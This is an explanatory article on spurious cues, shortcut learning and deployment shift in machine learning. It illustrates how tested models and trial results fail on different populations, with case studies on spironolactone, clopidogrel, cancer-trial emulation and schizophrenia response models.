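# Spurious cues and deployment shift in safety-critical AI: drug trials, night-time road markings and the tests that address them

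## How a system can pass its tests and fail in use

Developers build a machine-learning system by collecting examples, fitting a model to most of them, and testing it on the rest. A high score on that test is good evidence that the model will perform well on more data of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that it will perform well on different data. Systems used in hospitals and on roads encounter different data all the time, often without anyone noticing the change.

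A drug can help most of the patients in its trial but harm people over 75. If the trial enrolled very few people that old, their results barely move the average, so the drug looks good. Doctors then prescribe it to a population in which people over 75 are common. A model that learned from the trial data whom to treat would also have too little data on these patients when it was used in the clinic.

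Another hypothetical example is a car that uses a camera to keep its lane. Its makers tested it over thousands of kilometres, but one night it follows the wrong line because the road paint reflects the headlights in a way that makes the markings look quite different to the camera. The markings look ordinary to the driver, and nothing on the dashboard changes. A failure that gives the user no sign that anything is wrong is called a *silent failure*.

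The drug-trial and road-marking examples are illustrations. In each, the training and test data shared a feature (few old patients, one kind of paint) that the real setting lacked.

### Terms

The *training distribution* is the mix of situations a system's training data came from, including how often each occurs. *Deployment shift* is any difference between that mix and the situations the system meets in use. An *internal test* uses held-back data from the same source as the training data, so it shares any peculiarities of that source. An *external test* uses data from a source not used in training, such as another hospital, trial or city.

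A *core feature* predicts the right answer wherever the system has to work, while a *spurious cue* does so in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the standard example. If the cows in a photo collection mostly stand on grass and the camels on sand, a model can tell the animals apart by the ground under them, but this method fails for a camel on grass.

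There is a stricter version. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part and compares what each adds about the answer y:

- in training, P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core)
- in use, P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core)

So the spurious part adds information during training and none afterwards. This description leaves out cues that reverse. A cue that points to the wrong answer nine times in ten in use still carries plenty of information. The definition in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) covers reversal because it requires only that the cue's distribution for a given answer change between training and test while the core feature's stays the same. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that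 the field has not settled on one formal definition. The plain-language definition above is broad enough for both cases.

### Three kinds of shift

Here x is the input, y is the right answer and g is the *subgroup*, a part of the population or a set of situations whose results can be counted separately, such as older patients or wet roads at night. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines a shift as any difference in the joint distribution P(x, y).

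- The inputs change: P_train(x) ≠ P_use(x), while P(y | x) stays the same. A car whose data came from dry summer days meets wet winter nights. Any given image still calls for the same steering, but the images are now ones that were rare in training.
- The link between input and answer changes: P_train(y | x) ≠ P_use(y | x). Two patients have identical records, yet the drug helps the one in the trial and harms the one in the clinic, because something outside the record differs.
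- The subgroup shares change: P_train(g) ≠ P_use(g), while P(x, y | g) stays the same. Old patients respond as they always did. There are simply more of them.

Spurious correlation and subgroup shift overlap more than their formulas suggest. Cows and camels, each on grass or sand, make four subgroups. If only the shares of these subgroups change, the probability that an animal on grass is a cow can change too, even though the cows themselves are the same. This is why a researcher in MIT IMES's *How machine learning models can amplify inequities in medical diagnosis and treatment* treats a spurious correlation as a special case of subgroup shift.

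Not every shift does damage. In *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, David, Kundaje and colleagues assembled ten datasets with real shifts. On one, a model that classified land use from satellite images reached 55.7% accuracy in the Americas and 32.3% in Africa. But they found no substantial drop between daytime and night-time driving images when the training set was diverse enough. The lane-keeping car's camera system may therefore cope with darkness if its makers collected night data, and the trouble comes from conditions they didn't think to include.

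### Three kinds of hidden difference

A *hidden difference* is one between test and use that people cannot perceive, did not record, or saw and thought irrelevant.

The night-time lane markings are imperceptible in the sense that a driver can look straight at them and notice nothing. Other differences are easy to discover but go unrecorded. For example, a trial database may have no column for the other medicines a patient takes. A nurse could have asked about them, but if nobody wrote down the answer, no later analysis can recover it.

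Sometimes a difference is visible to everyone, but nobody recognises it as part of the problem. Stanford HAI recounts a 2019 study of chest images in which a model had to recognise a collapsed lung. Many of the images with the condition also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss patients who have not yet been treated, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

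How a spurious cue can be caught depends on what kind of cue it is. Inspecting the images more closely can reveal a visible object such as a tube, but never a pattern that humans can't perceive. Splitting the results by subgroup works only if someone recorded the subgroup for each case. Tests for cues before release have to work around both limits.

### When the cue beats the core feature

Suppose a system can use two features in a yes-or-no task, a spurious cue and a core feature. In the training data, the cue agrees with the right answer in 98% of cases and the core feature in 90%. In use, the core feature still agrees in 90% of cases, but the cue agrees in only 10%.

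| Rule | Score on the internal test | Score in use |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the cue | 98% | 10% |
| Follow the core feature | 90% | 90% |

Anyone who chooses a model by its internal score will choose one that relies on the cue. The test results don't reveal the problem, because the cue rule gets 20 of 1,000 held-back cases wrong, and these errors look like the usual hard cases.

If the two features err independently, the most accurate yes-or-no rule for the training data uses only the cue, even when the model has access to both features. In training, the cue is right and the core feature wrong in 9.8% of cases (0.98 × 0.10), and the reverse holds in 1.8% (0.02 × 0.90), so the cue is right in about 84% of disagreements. In use, the features disagree in 82% of cases, and the core feature is right in 81 of every 82 disagreements.

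*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) reports an experiment with almost this design. The experimenters trained networks to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, as low (0–4) or high (5–9). They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape agreed with the label 75% of the time. Then they coloured each digit red or green. The colour agreed with the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of a second, and 10% of the test set. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. A network that received only grey images scored 73.5% on the training sets and 73.0% on the test set.

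The experimenters reversed the colour on purpose, so the size of the drop doesn't indicate how often or how completely cues reverse in practice. The experiment does confirm the arithmetic on a real network, because ordinary training led the network to rely on the feature that scored better during training.

### When the average hides a subgroup

A model can also fail badly on a few people while its overall score stays excellent. Suppose 95% of cases belong to a majority on which the model is 99% accurate, and 5% to a subgroup on which it is 40% accurate. The overall accuracy is

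0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.9605, or 96.05%.

In 1,000 cases the model makes about 40 errors, 30 of them on the 50 people in the subgroup. In a clinic where the two groups are equally common, its accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 69.5%. The model and the patients in each group are the same, so the drop comes entirely from the change in the groups' shares.

Choosing a model by its average score can lead to the wrong choice. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports on a text classifier whose training data contained a cue, related to actors, that correlated with the label. With ordinary training, the classifier scored 87.0% on texts where the cue agreed with the label, 75.9% on clean texts and 57.4% on texts where the cue contradicted the label. A classifier trained to rely less on such cues scored 72.6%, 71.6% and 67.1% on the same three groups. The mean scores are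 73.4% for the first classifier and 70.4% for the second. Someone who compared only the means would pick the first, which relies more on the cue, because its higher score where the cue agrees with the label more than offsets its lower score where the cue contradicts it.

Across many models, those that score higher on familiar data tend to score higher on unfamiliar data too, a pattern researchers call accuracy-on-the-line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that this pattern, which many have taken as a sign that harmful cues are rare, can come from averaging. They searched the unfamiliar data for subsets on which the models that scored higher on familiar data scored lower. Jarvis (2026) reports in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that some of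 the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of the patients at a second, while their average there remained high.

The 75% figure is best read as what a determined search can find, since a search that selects its examples after the fact will always find something. The figure is still hard to dismiss, because the subsets had recognisable content in common and the researchers separated out examples that were merely difficult.

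### Why training picks up cues

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization in the literature, adjusts a model until its average error on the training examples is as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer for example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures how far apart the two answers are. The sum does not depend on why an answer is right. Salaudeen told Jarvis that a model can use "anything that's in the data that's correlated with a decision".

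A spurious cue is sometimes also the best information available. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may have reflected things the doctors knew about the patient that no photograph shows. A model therefore had to use the ink to reach the lowest possible error on those data, and more training of the same sort would not have helped.

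But a network can rely on a cue that predicts less well than the core feature if the cue is easier to learn. Shah and colleagues showed this in 2020 with pairs of images, as *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts. Each example joined a handwritten 0 to a photo of a car, or a handwritten 1 to a photo of a truck, so either half was enough to give the answer. Every network they trained used only the digit, and swapping the photo did not change its answer. The 2026 paper analyses the strongest components inside such networks and shows that they generally do pick up the car-or-truck half. The networks seem to learn the harder feature without using it, which is more hopeful than if they had not learned it at all.

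LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a result of this kind for a small network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a string of d entries, each +1 or −1. The right answer is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match, a function called exclusive or (XOR). Neither entry predicts the answer alone, so the network has to combine them. The third entry is the cue, and it equals the right answer except in a share λ of cases. When trained on about as much data as it would need to learn XOR without the cue, the network comes to follow the cue, even though the core feature is always right and the cue is not. As d grows, its accuracy tends to 100% on the cases where the cue agrees with the right answer and to 0% on the exceptions.

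In the proof, the weights on the cue and the weights on the XOR pattern both grow in proportion to their size early in training, but the cue gets an extra push at each step that is larger by a factor of roughly √d. Soon the network can classify most examples correctly by a wide margin using the cue alone. Those examples then contribute almost nothing to further updates, so the weights on the XOR pattern stop growing before they have any influence.

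The assumptions are narrow. The network has two layers of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. It starts from small random weights and learns by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of making small corrections after each batch of data, with fresh data in every batch. The most restrictive assumption is that λ shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log d, so exceptions become vanishingly rare. In simulations at d = 100 with a fixed and large enough share of exceptions, the network did eventually learn XOR, in a separate set of neurons, and kept the cue as well. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove this only for an idealized single neuron. Still, the contrast suggests that the few training cases where the cue is wrong matter far more than their number would indicate.

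How much data changes the outcome is the subject of Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They model a network as if it looked for the shortest description of its training data, with a total cost of

L(p) + N × (average bits needed per label, given p)

where L(p) is the length of the rule p itself and N is the number of examples. A longer rule has to earn its keep. If the core rule takes 50,000 bits more to describe than the cue rule and saves half a bit per label, it pays off only after 100,000 examples. Below that the cue is the better bargain.

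So more data should drive out simple cues, and in tests with coloured digits it did. But the same formula has a second crossing point, after which there is enough data to make it worth learning complicated cues that identify where an example came from, such as the many arbitrary watermarks that the experimenters added to their images. Those cues can fail in a new place too. A preference for simple rules therefore protects a model from cues more complex than the core feature but makes it more likely to rely on simpler ones. More data from the same source helps before the first crossing point but can do harm after the second. Marty and colleagues tested for the two points only on a partly artificial benchmark, so their results do not show where the points lie for hospital or road data.

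*Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks learn simple statistics first (the average difference between classes, then how features vary together, then subtler structure), but suggests that they may actually prefer *frequent* patterns, which in most data happen to be the simple ones. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a cue is learned faster early on if it is both common in the data and stronger than the core feature. This result fits either explanation. The difference matters to a developer when a cue is simple but rare, and there is little evidence about such cues.

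### Equal scores, different models

Two models trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways, so the data alone do not determine which features a model uses. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues named the reason *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models with equally good internal scores and nothing in the procedure determines which one it returns.

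Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a textbook model, β describes how fast the disease spreads and D is how long people stay infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. Many pairs of β and D fit those data equally well but give forecasts of the peak that differ by orders of magnitude.

The same thing happened with real networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a network's starting weights. On ordinary test images they averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, and a model's rank on the ordinary images did little to predict its rank on the pixelated ones. They also trained ten models to detect diabetic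 eye disease from photographs of the retina. Performance varied more between models on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set, though with only 287 photographs from the new camera, this result is more suggestive than conclusive. Across a thousand genetic predictors of eye pressure, performance on British participants had a rank correlation of only 0.135 with performance on non-British ones, so picking the predictor that scored best on British participants was not far from picking one at random for use on the others.

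Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 medical-imaging models. In the main experiments, they trained 50 models for each pairing of dataset and network design, varying only the starting weights of the last layer. Statistical tests could distinguish only two of these 1,000 models from the best in their group. Yet a patient's diagnosis could depend on those starting weights. The share of images affected ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood-cell models to 50% for one set of breast-ultrasound models, even though the test images came from the same source as the training data.

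A developer can detect underspecification by retraining the model several times and checking whether the copies disagree on unfamiliar data. This check does not reveal reliance on the surgical ink. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that their models misclassified with near-perfect agreement, and fifty classifiers that all rely on the ink would agree just as closely.

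## When the people treated differ from the people in the trial

A randomised trial assigns each patient by chance either to the drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo. With enough patients, the two groups have about the same mix of ages, illnesses, habits and even traits that nobody measured. If the groups then fare differently, the drug is the likely cause.

The trial protocol excludes some people, doctors invite the patients they think will cope, and some of those decline. Randomisation happens only after this selection, so it makes the two groups resemble each other but not the patients who take the drug later.

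How much this matters depends on how far the drug's effect varies between subgroups. The average effect in any population is

average effect = Σ (share of subgroup g) × (effect in subgroup g)

where the sum runs over all subgroups. In the earlier example of a drug that harms people over 75, suppose that 90% of the trial's patients are 75 or younger and gain 10 good outcomes per 100 people treated, while the 10% who are older lose 20. The trial shows

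0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × (−20) = +7

If 60% of the patients treated later are over 75, the effect on them is

0.40 × 10 + 0.60 × (−20) = −8

The trial's average of +7 is correct for its participants. The two calculations differ only in the share of patients over 75, and the average turns negative once that share exceeds a third.

If the trial excluded a subgroup, that subgroup's share is zero and its effect drops out of the sum. Even a large trial then contains no information about that subgroup.

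### Spironolactone after RALES

Spironolactone blocks aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt and excrete potassium. The evidence for using it in severe heart failure came from the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES), which Pitt, Zannad and colleagues (1999) reported in *The effect of spironolactone on morbidity and mortality*. They gave 822 patients 25 mg a day and 841 a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after an average of 24 months, because 35% of the spironolactone group had died, compared with 46% of the placebo group.

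The known danger of spironolactone was hyperkalaemia, an excess of potassium in the blood that can stop the heart. The RALES patients were also taking ACE inhibitors, a standard heart-failure treatment that raises potassium too. Yet only 14 patients on spironolactone and 10 on placebo had readings above 6 mmol/l.

The trial's design helps explain this. The trial excluded anyone with potassium above 5 mmol/l, or with creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly, above 2.5 mg/dl. Its doctors tested patients' blood every four weeks for the first 12 weeks, every three months for the rest of the first year and every six months after that, according to Pfizer's *14.1 Heart Failure*, a section of the drug's label.

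Doctors outside the trial took up the drug quickly. Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues (2004), in *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study*, linked prescription and hospital records for more than 1.3 million people aged 66 or over in Ontario. These are their figures for patients who took ACE inhibitors and had recently been in hospital with heart failure:

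| Per 1,000 patients | 1994 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 |
| Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths associated with hyperkalaemia | 0.3 | 2.0 |

In 2001 alone, there were an estimated 560 more admissions than expected (95% confidence interval 285 to 754) and 73 more deaths in hospital (27 to 120). Deaths from all causes and readmissions for heart failure did not fall significantly after RALES was published, although the trial had found large reductions in deaths and in hospital stays for heart failure. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes in care, but prescriptions rose immediately after publication, and the drug is known to raise potassium.

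Many of the patients prescribed spironolactone after RALES would not have qualified for the trial. *Adoption of spironolactone therapy for older patients with heart failure* (Masoudi et al., 2005) examined two national samples, each of more than 9,000 Americans aged 65 or over who were leaving hospital after treatment for heart failure. The share prescribed spironolactone at discharge rose from 3.0% before RALES to 21.3% after it, and 30.9% of the later prescriptions went to people outside the trial's criteria. Among patients whose potassium was already 5.0 mmol/l or higher, 22.8% got the drug, slightly more than in the sample as a whole. About three quarters of the patients who met the criteria did not get it.

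These differences were known and ignored. RALES had published its criteria, and a routine blood test was enough to check a patient against them.

Part of the kidney problem did not show up in creatinine readings. Ko, Juurlink and colleagues (2006) studied patients in Ontario who were taking spironolactone. Their average age was 75, compared with 65 in RALES, and only 8% had creatinine above the trial's limit. But about 70% had at least moderately reduced kidney function according to their filtration rate, a more direct measure. Muscle produces creatinine, so a frail old person with little muscle can have a normal reading despite poor kidney function. RALES also used creatinine and must have admitted some such patients, so the 70% is not the share it would have excluded.

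The care patients received also differed from care in the trial. HCPLive (2006) describes a study in which only two thirds of patients on spironolactone had their potassium and creatinine tested at all.

Wei, Struthers and colleagues (2010), in *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity*, dispute that wider prescribing must cause this harm. They studied Tayside, a Scottish region of about 400,000 people. Among heart-failure patients like those in the Ontario table, spironolactone use rose from 19.8 per 100 in early 1999 to 70.1 per 100 in late 2001, far above Ontario's level. Yet the region's hospitals admitted only two people for hyperkalaemia in the last quarter of 2001, and the rate of outpatient potassium readings above 6 mmol/l fell.

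Wei and colleagues credit careful monitoring. Their figures show about five potassium tests per patient in each half-year, both before and after RALES, so Tayside's doctors seem to have kept testing frequently as the number of patients doubled.

The comparison with Ontario is loose because the Tayside patients included younger people, the analysis did not adjust for other risks, and a small region has few admissions to count. Of the heart-failure patients in Tayside who developed hyperkalaemia, 76% had an earlier creatinine reading near or above the RALES limit. So the Scottish data also suggest that poor kidney function contributed to the hyperkalaemia, and that close monitoring can prevent much of the harm.

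### Clopidogrel and the CYP2C19 gene

Clopidogrel prevents blood clots, but only after liver enzymes convert it into its active form. One of those enzymes is CYP2C19, and some people carry loss-of-function variants of its gene, which reduce or abolish the enzyme's activity. Doctors cannot detect these variants by examining a patient. The trials that established the drug did not record them either, and researchers identified them only later, from stored DNA.

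The Hospitalist reports that about 30% of whites, 40% of blacks and 55% of East Asians carry a reduced-function variant. Poor metabolisers, who carry two such variants, make up 2% to 14% of Americans, according to PBS (2010). If the drug helps carriers less, its average benefit will be smaller in East Asia than in a trial whose patients were mostly white.

Two studies from 2009 suggested that clopidogrel helps carriers less. As The Hospitalist reported, Jessica Mega and colleagues tested healthy volunteers and found less of the active drug in the blood of carriers. They then followed 1,477 patients who took clopidogrel for acute coronary syndromes (heart attacks and the unstable chest pain that can precede them). Of the carriers, 12.1% had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 8.0% of the others. *Genetic determinants of response to clopidogrel and cardiovascular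 events* reported a similar pattern after heart attacks, which was strongest in patients who had had a procedure to open a coronary artery. On 12 March 2010 the US drug regulator, the FDA (2010), added a boxed warning about poor metabolisers to the drug's label.

But every patient in those comparisons was taking clopidogrel. More heart attacks among carriers could mean the drug works less well in them, or that they would have had more heart attacks anyway. Distinguishing the two explanations requires comparing treated carriers with untreated carriers.

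*Effects of CYP2C19 Genotype on Outcomes of Clopidogrel Treatment* (Paré, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) compared clopidogrel with placebo in carriers and non-carriers of CYP2C19 variants. The study genotyped 5,059 patients from CURE, a placebo-controlled trial in acute coronary syndromes. Among carriers, 8.0% of those on clopidogrel had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, against 11.6% on placebo. Among non-carriers, the figures were 9.5% and 13.0%. The drug prevented about 3.5 events per 100 patients in both groups, so the variants made no visible difference to its benefit.

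Paré and colleagues also show how the lack of a placebo group can mislead. In a second trial, of patients with an irregular heartbeat, carriers on clopidogrel had major bleeding at about 2.5 times the rate of non-carriers, which looks like an interaction between gene and drug. Once they included the placebo patients, the interaction was not significant. But the example is weaker than they suggest, because carriers on placebo bled at only 1.13 times the rate of non-carriers, and with 23 major bleeds in the placebo group, the data can't show whether clopidogrel changed that ratio.

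CURE does not settle the matter for everyone either. Only 14.5% of the genotyped patients received a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, compared with more than 70% in the earlier studies, and clopidogrel's greatest benefit is preventing clots in stents. Only 116 patients were poor metabolisers, the group named in the FDA's warning. Four of the 61 on clopidogrel had an event, as did six of the 55 on placebo, far too few to tell whether the drug worked in them. The analysis also excluded patients whose ancestry was not European or Latin American, because there were so few. The drug's makers paid for the study.

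The evidence available in 2010 showed that carriers get less of the active drug, and it made harm after stenting plausible. The best comparison found no loss of benefit in patients treated without a stent.

### Cancer drugs outside their trials

In *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients*, Orcutt, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked beyond single traits such as kidney function and CYP2C19 to patients' baseline life expectancy. They tried to reproduce 11 well-known trials in advanced lung, breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, all of which had favoured the new treatment, from the health records of about 280 American clinics. In this method, called trial emulation, researchers pick out patients who happened to receive one of the treatments the trial compared and analyse them as if they had taken part.

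Orcutt and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict survival from the time of advanced diagnosis, using age, weight loss, blood tests and other recorded facts. For each trial, they ranked the matching patients by predicted risk of death and divided them into thirds. Doctors had chosen these patients' treatments, so the treated and comparison groups differed from the start. Orcutt and colleagues therefore gave some patients more weight than others until the two groups roughly matched on what the records contained, and then compared survival.

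One of the 11 was KEYNOTE-189, which tested an immunotherapy drug added to chemotherapy in lung cancer. The table gives median survival in months:

| Patients | With the new drug | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| Emulation, low risk | 23.9 | 19.8 |
| Emulation, medium risk | 12.4 | 11.0 |
| Emulation, high risk | 5.1 | 4.7 |

Patients in the trial gained more than 11 months, while high-risk patients in the clinics gained less than two weeks. Across the 11 trials, the median gain was smaller than the published gain by 2.3 months in low-risk patients, 4.2 months in medium-risk patients and 5.7 months in high-risk patients.

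Eligibility rules explain little of this. About 60% of the high-risk patients met the trials' strict criteria, and when Orcutt and colleagues kept only patients who met them, the gains mostly stayed within three months of the first estimates. Three months is a large margin relative to the gains, but the result fits their suggestion that doctors tend to recruit patients with better prospects, regardless of the eligibility rules.

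Some of the decline in months gained occurs because the same proportional benefit adds fewer months when survival is shorter. A drug that lengthens survival by a fifth adds four months to twenty but only one month to five. In the KEYNOTE-189 emulation, median survival with the drug was 1.21 times as long as without it in low-risk patients and 1.09 times as long in high-risk patients. This ratio declines much less than the number of months gained, but a patient deciding whether to accept the side effects will still care about the months.

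The gap between the emulations and the trials is harder to interpret. Even with strict criteria and all risk groups combined, only five of the 11 emulations gave a treatment effect inside the original trial's confidence interval, and the effects were 35% weaker on average. The true benefit may be smaller in ordinary clinics. But the new drugs would also look less effective than they are if doctors gave them to people who were sicker in ways that nobody recorded, and more than half of the patients had no recorded rating of how well they coped with daily life. This problem is less likely to distort the comparison between risk groups than the comparison with the trials, but it could affect both.

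### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to enrol a wider range of patients, because a trial can't estimate a treatment's effect on a group it leaves out. A *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial on the Ontario study, reprinted in part by KevinMD (2004), urged researchers to include as many kinds of patient as possible. But some exclusions protect people, and RALES had good reason to keep out patients with failing kidneys. Wider entry rules also do little if doctors keep inviting the fitter patients. Even when a trial includes a group, its average result can hide harm to that group, as it did for people over 75 in the imaginary trial at the start of this section.

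Researchers therefore have to examine the subgroups separately, and each subgroup has fewer patients than the whole trial. Suppose the imaginary trial had 1,000 patients, split evenly between drug and placebo, and about half of them did well. The standard error of the overall effect would be about 3 good outcomes per 100. For the 100 patients over 75, it would be about 10 per 100. If the drug actually reduced good outcomes in that group by 20 per 100, the usual significance test would miss the harm roughly half the time.

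Testing many subgroups creates the opposite problem. If a drug works equally well in everyone and researchers run 20 independent subgroup tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) notes that small groups are "both hard to estimate and easy to discover by chance", and that researchers who use the same data to find a subgroup and measure its effect will overstate the evidence. The clopidogrel work contains a possible example. In CURE, people with a variant that makes the enzyme *more* active seemed to benefit more from the drug (P = 0.02), but Paré and colleagues did not see this in their second, smaller trial.

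Choosing the subgroups before the trial and repeating the test in new patients both help. So does distinguishing, as Bi and colleagues do, between a group that does badly and a group in which the treatment has less effect. The 2009 clopidogrel studies could identify only groups that did badly, and a model of drug response has the same limitation if it learns only from patients who took the drug.

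When researchers know how the two populations differ, they can reweight the trial. Each patient in subgroup g counts with weight

(share of g among the people to be treated) / (share of g in the trial)

In the imaginary trial, each younger patient gets a weight of 0.40/0.90, or 0.44, and each older patient a weight of 0.60/0.10, or 6. The weighted average is −8, the correct answer for the clinic. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends mostly on the 100 older patients. By a standard approximation, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, the 1,000 weighted patients give about as much precision as 265 unweighted ones.

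Reweighting also requires every relevant subgroup to be present in the trial and recorded in both populations. It cannot account for the patients RALES excluded, because their share of the trial was zero, and nobody could have reweighted the clopidogrel trials by genotype before the DNA tests. Within each subgroup, the drug must also work the same way in the clinic as in the trial, which for spironolactone would have required blood testing similar to the trial's.

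Matching patients on recorded traits can be misleading, as a study described in *Heart failure medication after a first hospital admission* shows. Researchers selected real patients on spironolactone who resembled those in RALES, and one-year survival was almost the same in the two groups, at just over 80%. But when they compared these patients with closely matched people who did not take the drug, spironolactone appeared to increase deaths substantially. The paper attributes this to confounding by indication, meaning doctors had prescribed the drug to people who were already more likely to die, for reasons the matching did not capture.

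Surveillance after approval requires fewer assumptions about who the patients will be, and it can reveal harms too rare for a trial of ordinary size, but it is slow. Juurlink and colleagues published their Ontario figures nearly five years after RALES. Poor metabolism first appeared on the clopidogrel label in May 2009, and the boxed warning followed after more evidence, including a 40-patient study that the FDA had required the manufacturer to do, as MDedge reported.

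It also works better for some failures than others. Admissions for hyperkalaemia were rare in Ontario before RALES and have their own diagnosis in hospital records, so a rise stood out. When clopidogrel fails, the patient has a heart attack or a stroke, which heart patients sometimes have on any treatment, so the record doesn't show whether it happened because the drug was never activated.

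## Models of drug response that fail in the next trial

A geneticist who suspects that CYP2C19 affects drug response can test that one gene, while a machine-learning model can search all the data a trial recorded for signs of which patients will improve. Such a model would be especially useful to psychiatrists, who still choose drugs by trial and error.

Researchers usually train a drug-response model on one trial and test it on patients held back from the same trial. A review of models for migraine drugs, *Predicting Pharmacological Treatment Response in Migraine Using AI/ML* (2025), found that 10 of 12 studies had run only internal tests.

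### One set of models, four tests

In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) had data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, so they could check the same models in other trials. Two trials enrolled adults with chronic illness, and the other three enrolled adults in a first episode, older adults, and teenagers, respectively. All five included a placebo group and rated symptoms on the same 30-item scale. Of the 1,962 people enrolled, 1,513 had ratings at four weeks. The models predicted remission at that point, defined as having eight core symptoms mild or absent.

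Each model had 217 predictors, including age, psychiatric history, symptom ratings, blood and urine tests, and whether the patient got the drug or the placebo. Some predictors combined the treatment with another fact about the patient, so a model could in principle learn that the drug helps some people more than others.

The method was elastic net regression, which gives each predictor a weight b and chooses the weights that minimise

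prediction error + λ [α Σ|b| + ½(1 − α) Σb²]

The part after the plus sign penalizes large weights. A larger λ strengthens the penalty, and a larger α sets more of the weak predictors' weights to exactly zero. Chekroud and colleagues tried 400 combinations of λ and α.

They scored the models by *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on patients with remission and its accuracy on patients without remission. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, however common remission is.

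| Patients used for the test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients the model was trained on | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 models |
| Held-back patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 models |
| Patients from another trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 pairs |
| Patients from the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 trials |

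The second row comes from cross-validation. Chekroud and colleagues divided each trial at random into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested on every part. They did this with ten different random divisions and averaged the 100 scores. For the third row, they applied each trial's final model to each of the other four trials.

The last row shows *leave-one-trial-out* testing. Models trained on four trials at once did no better than models trained on a single trial, although training on several trials might help a model ignore what is peculiar to each. The result was the same for other definitions of improvement and for random forests, which can detect complicated combinations of predictors.

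### Overfitting and failure to transfer

The models scored 0.72 within a single dataset, and much of that score did not reflect real predictive ability, even within the trial. An editor's summary published with the paper wrongly describes this performance as perfect.

The total fall, from 0.72 to 0.54, is 0.18. Two thirds of it, from 0.72 to 0.60, appears when the model is tested on new patients from its own trial, so differences between trials can't be the cause of that part. This is *overfitting*, which means the model has fitted chance patterns in the patients it was trained on. If all 217 predictors were useless, about 11 would still pass the usual 5% significance test in any one trial, and mostly different ones would pass in the next. The trial of older adults had only 99 patients, fewer than half the number of predictors.

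Only the remaining fall, from 0.60 to 0.54, can come from patterns that were real in one trial and absent or different in another. A spurious cue would cause this kind of loss, called failure to transfer, and cross-validation can't detect it.

The smaller fall still removed more than half of the models' advantage over chance, which was 0.10 on new patients from the same trial and only 0.04 on patients from another trial.

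The 0.60 is probably a little too high, because Chekroud and colleagues used the same ten-part splits of the data to choose among the 400 penalty settings and to report the chosen setting's score. The best of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. The true loss from moving to a new trial may therefore be smaller than 0.06.

The results also do not show that the models were worthless elsewhere. Only 24 of the 99 older adults had a remission, so balanced accuracy on that trial has a standard error of about 0.06. With that much error, a model with a true balanced accuracy of 0.60 would be statistically indistinguishable from chance more than half the time.

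### What might differ between trials

Chekroud and colleagues did not identify any particular spurious cue. They offer three possible reasons why models might not transfer.

One possible explanation is that the patients differ too much between trials, since the diagnosis of schizophrenia covers people at very different stages of illness. But the models also did poorly between the most similar trials. The three pairs of trials on which the models beat chance all involved the adult trials, and the models did not consistently beat chance on these pairs under other definitions of improvement.

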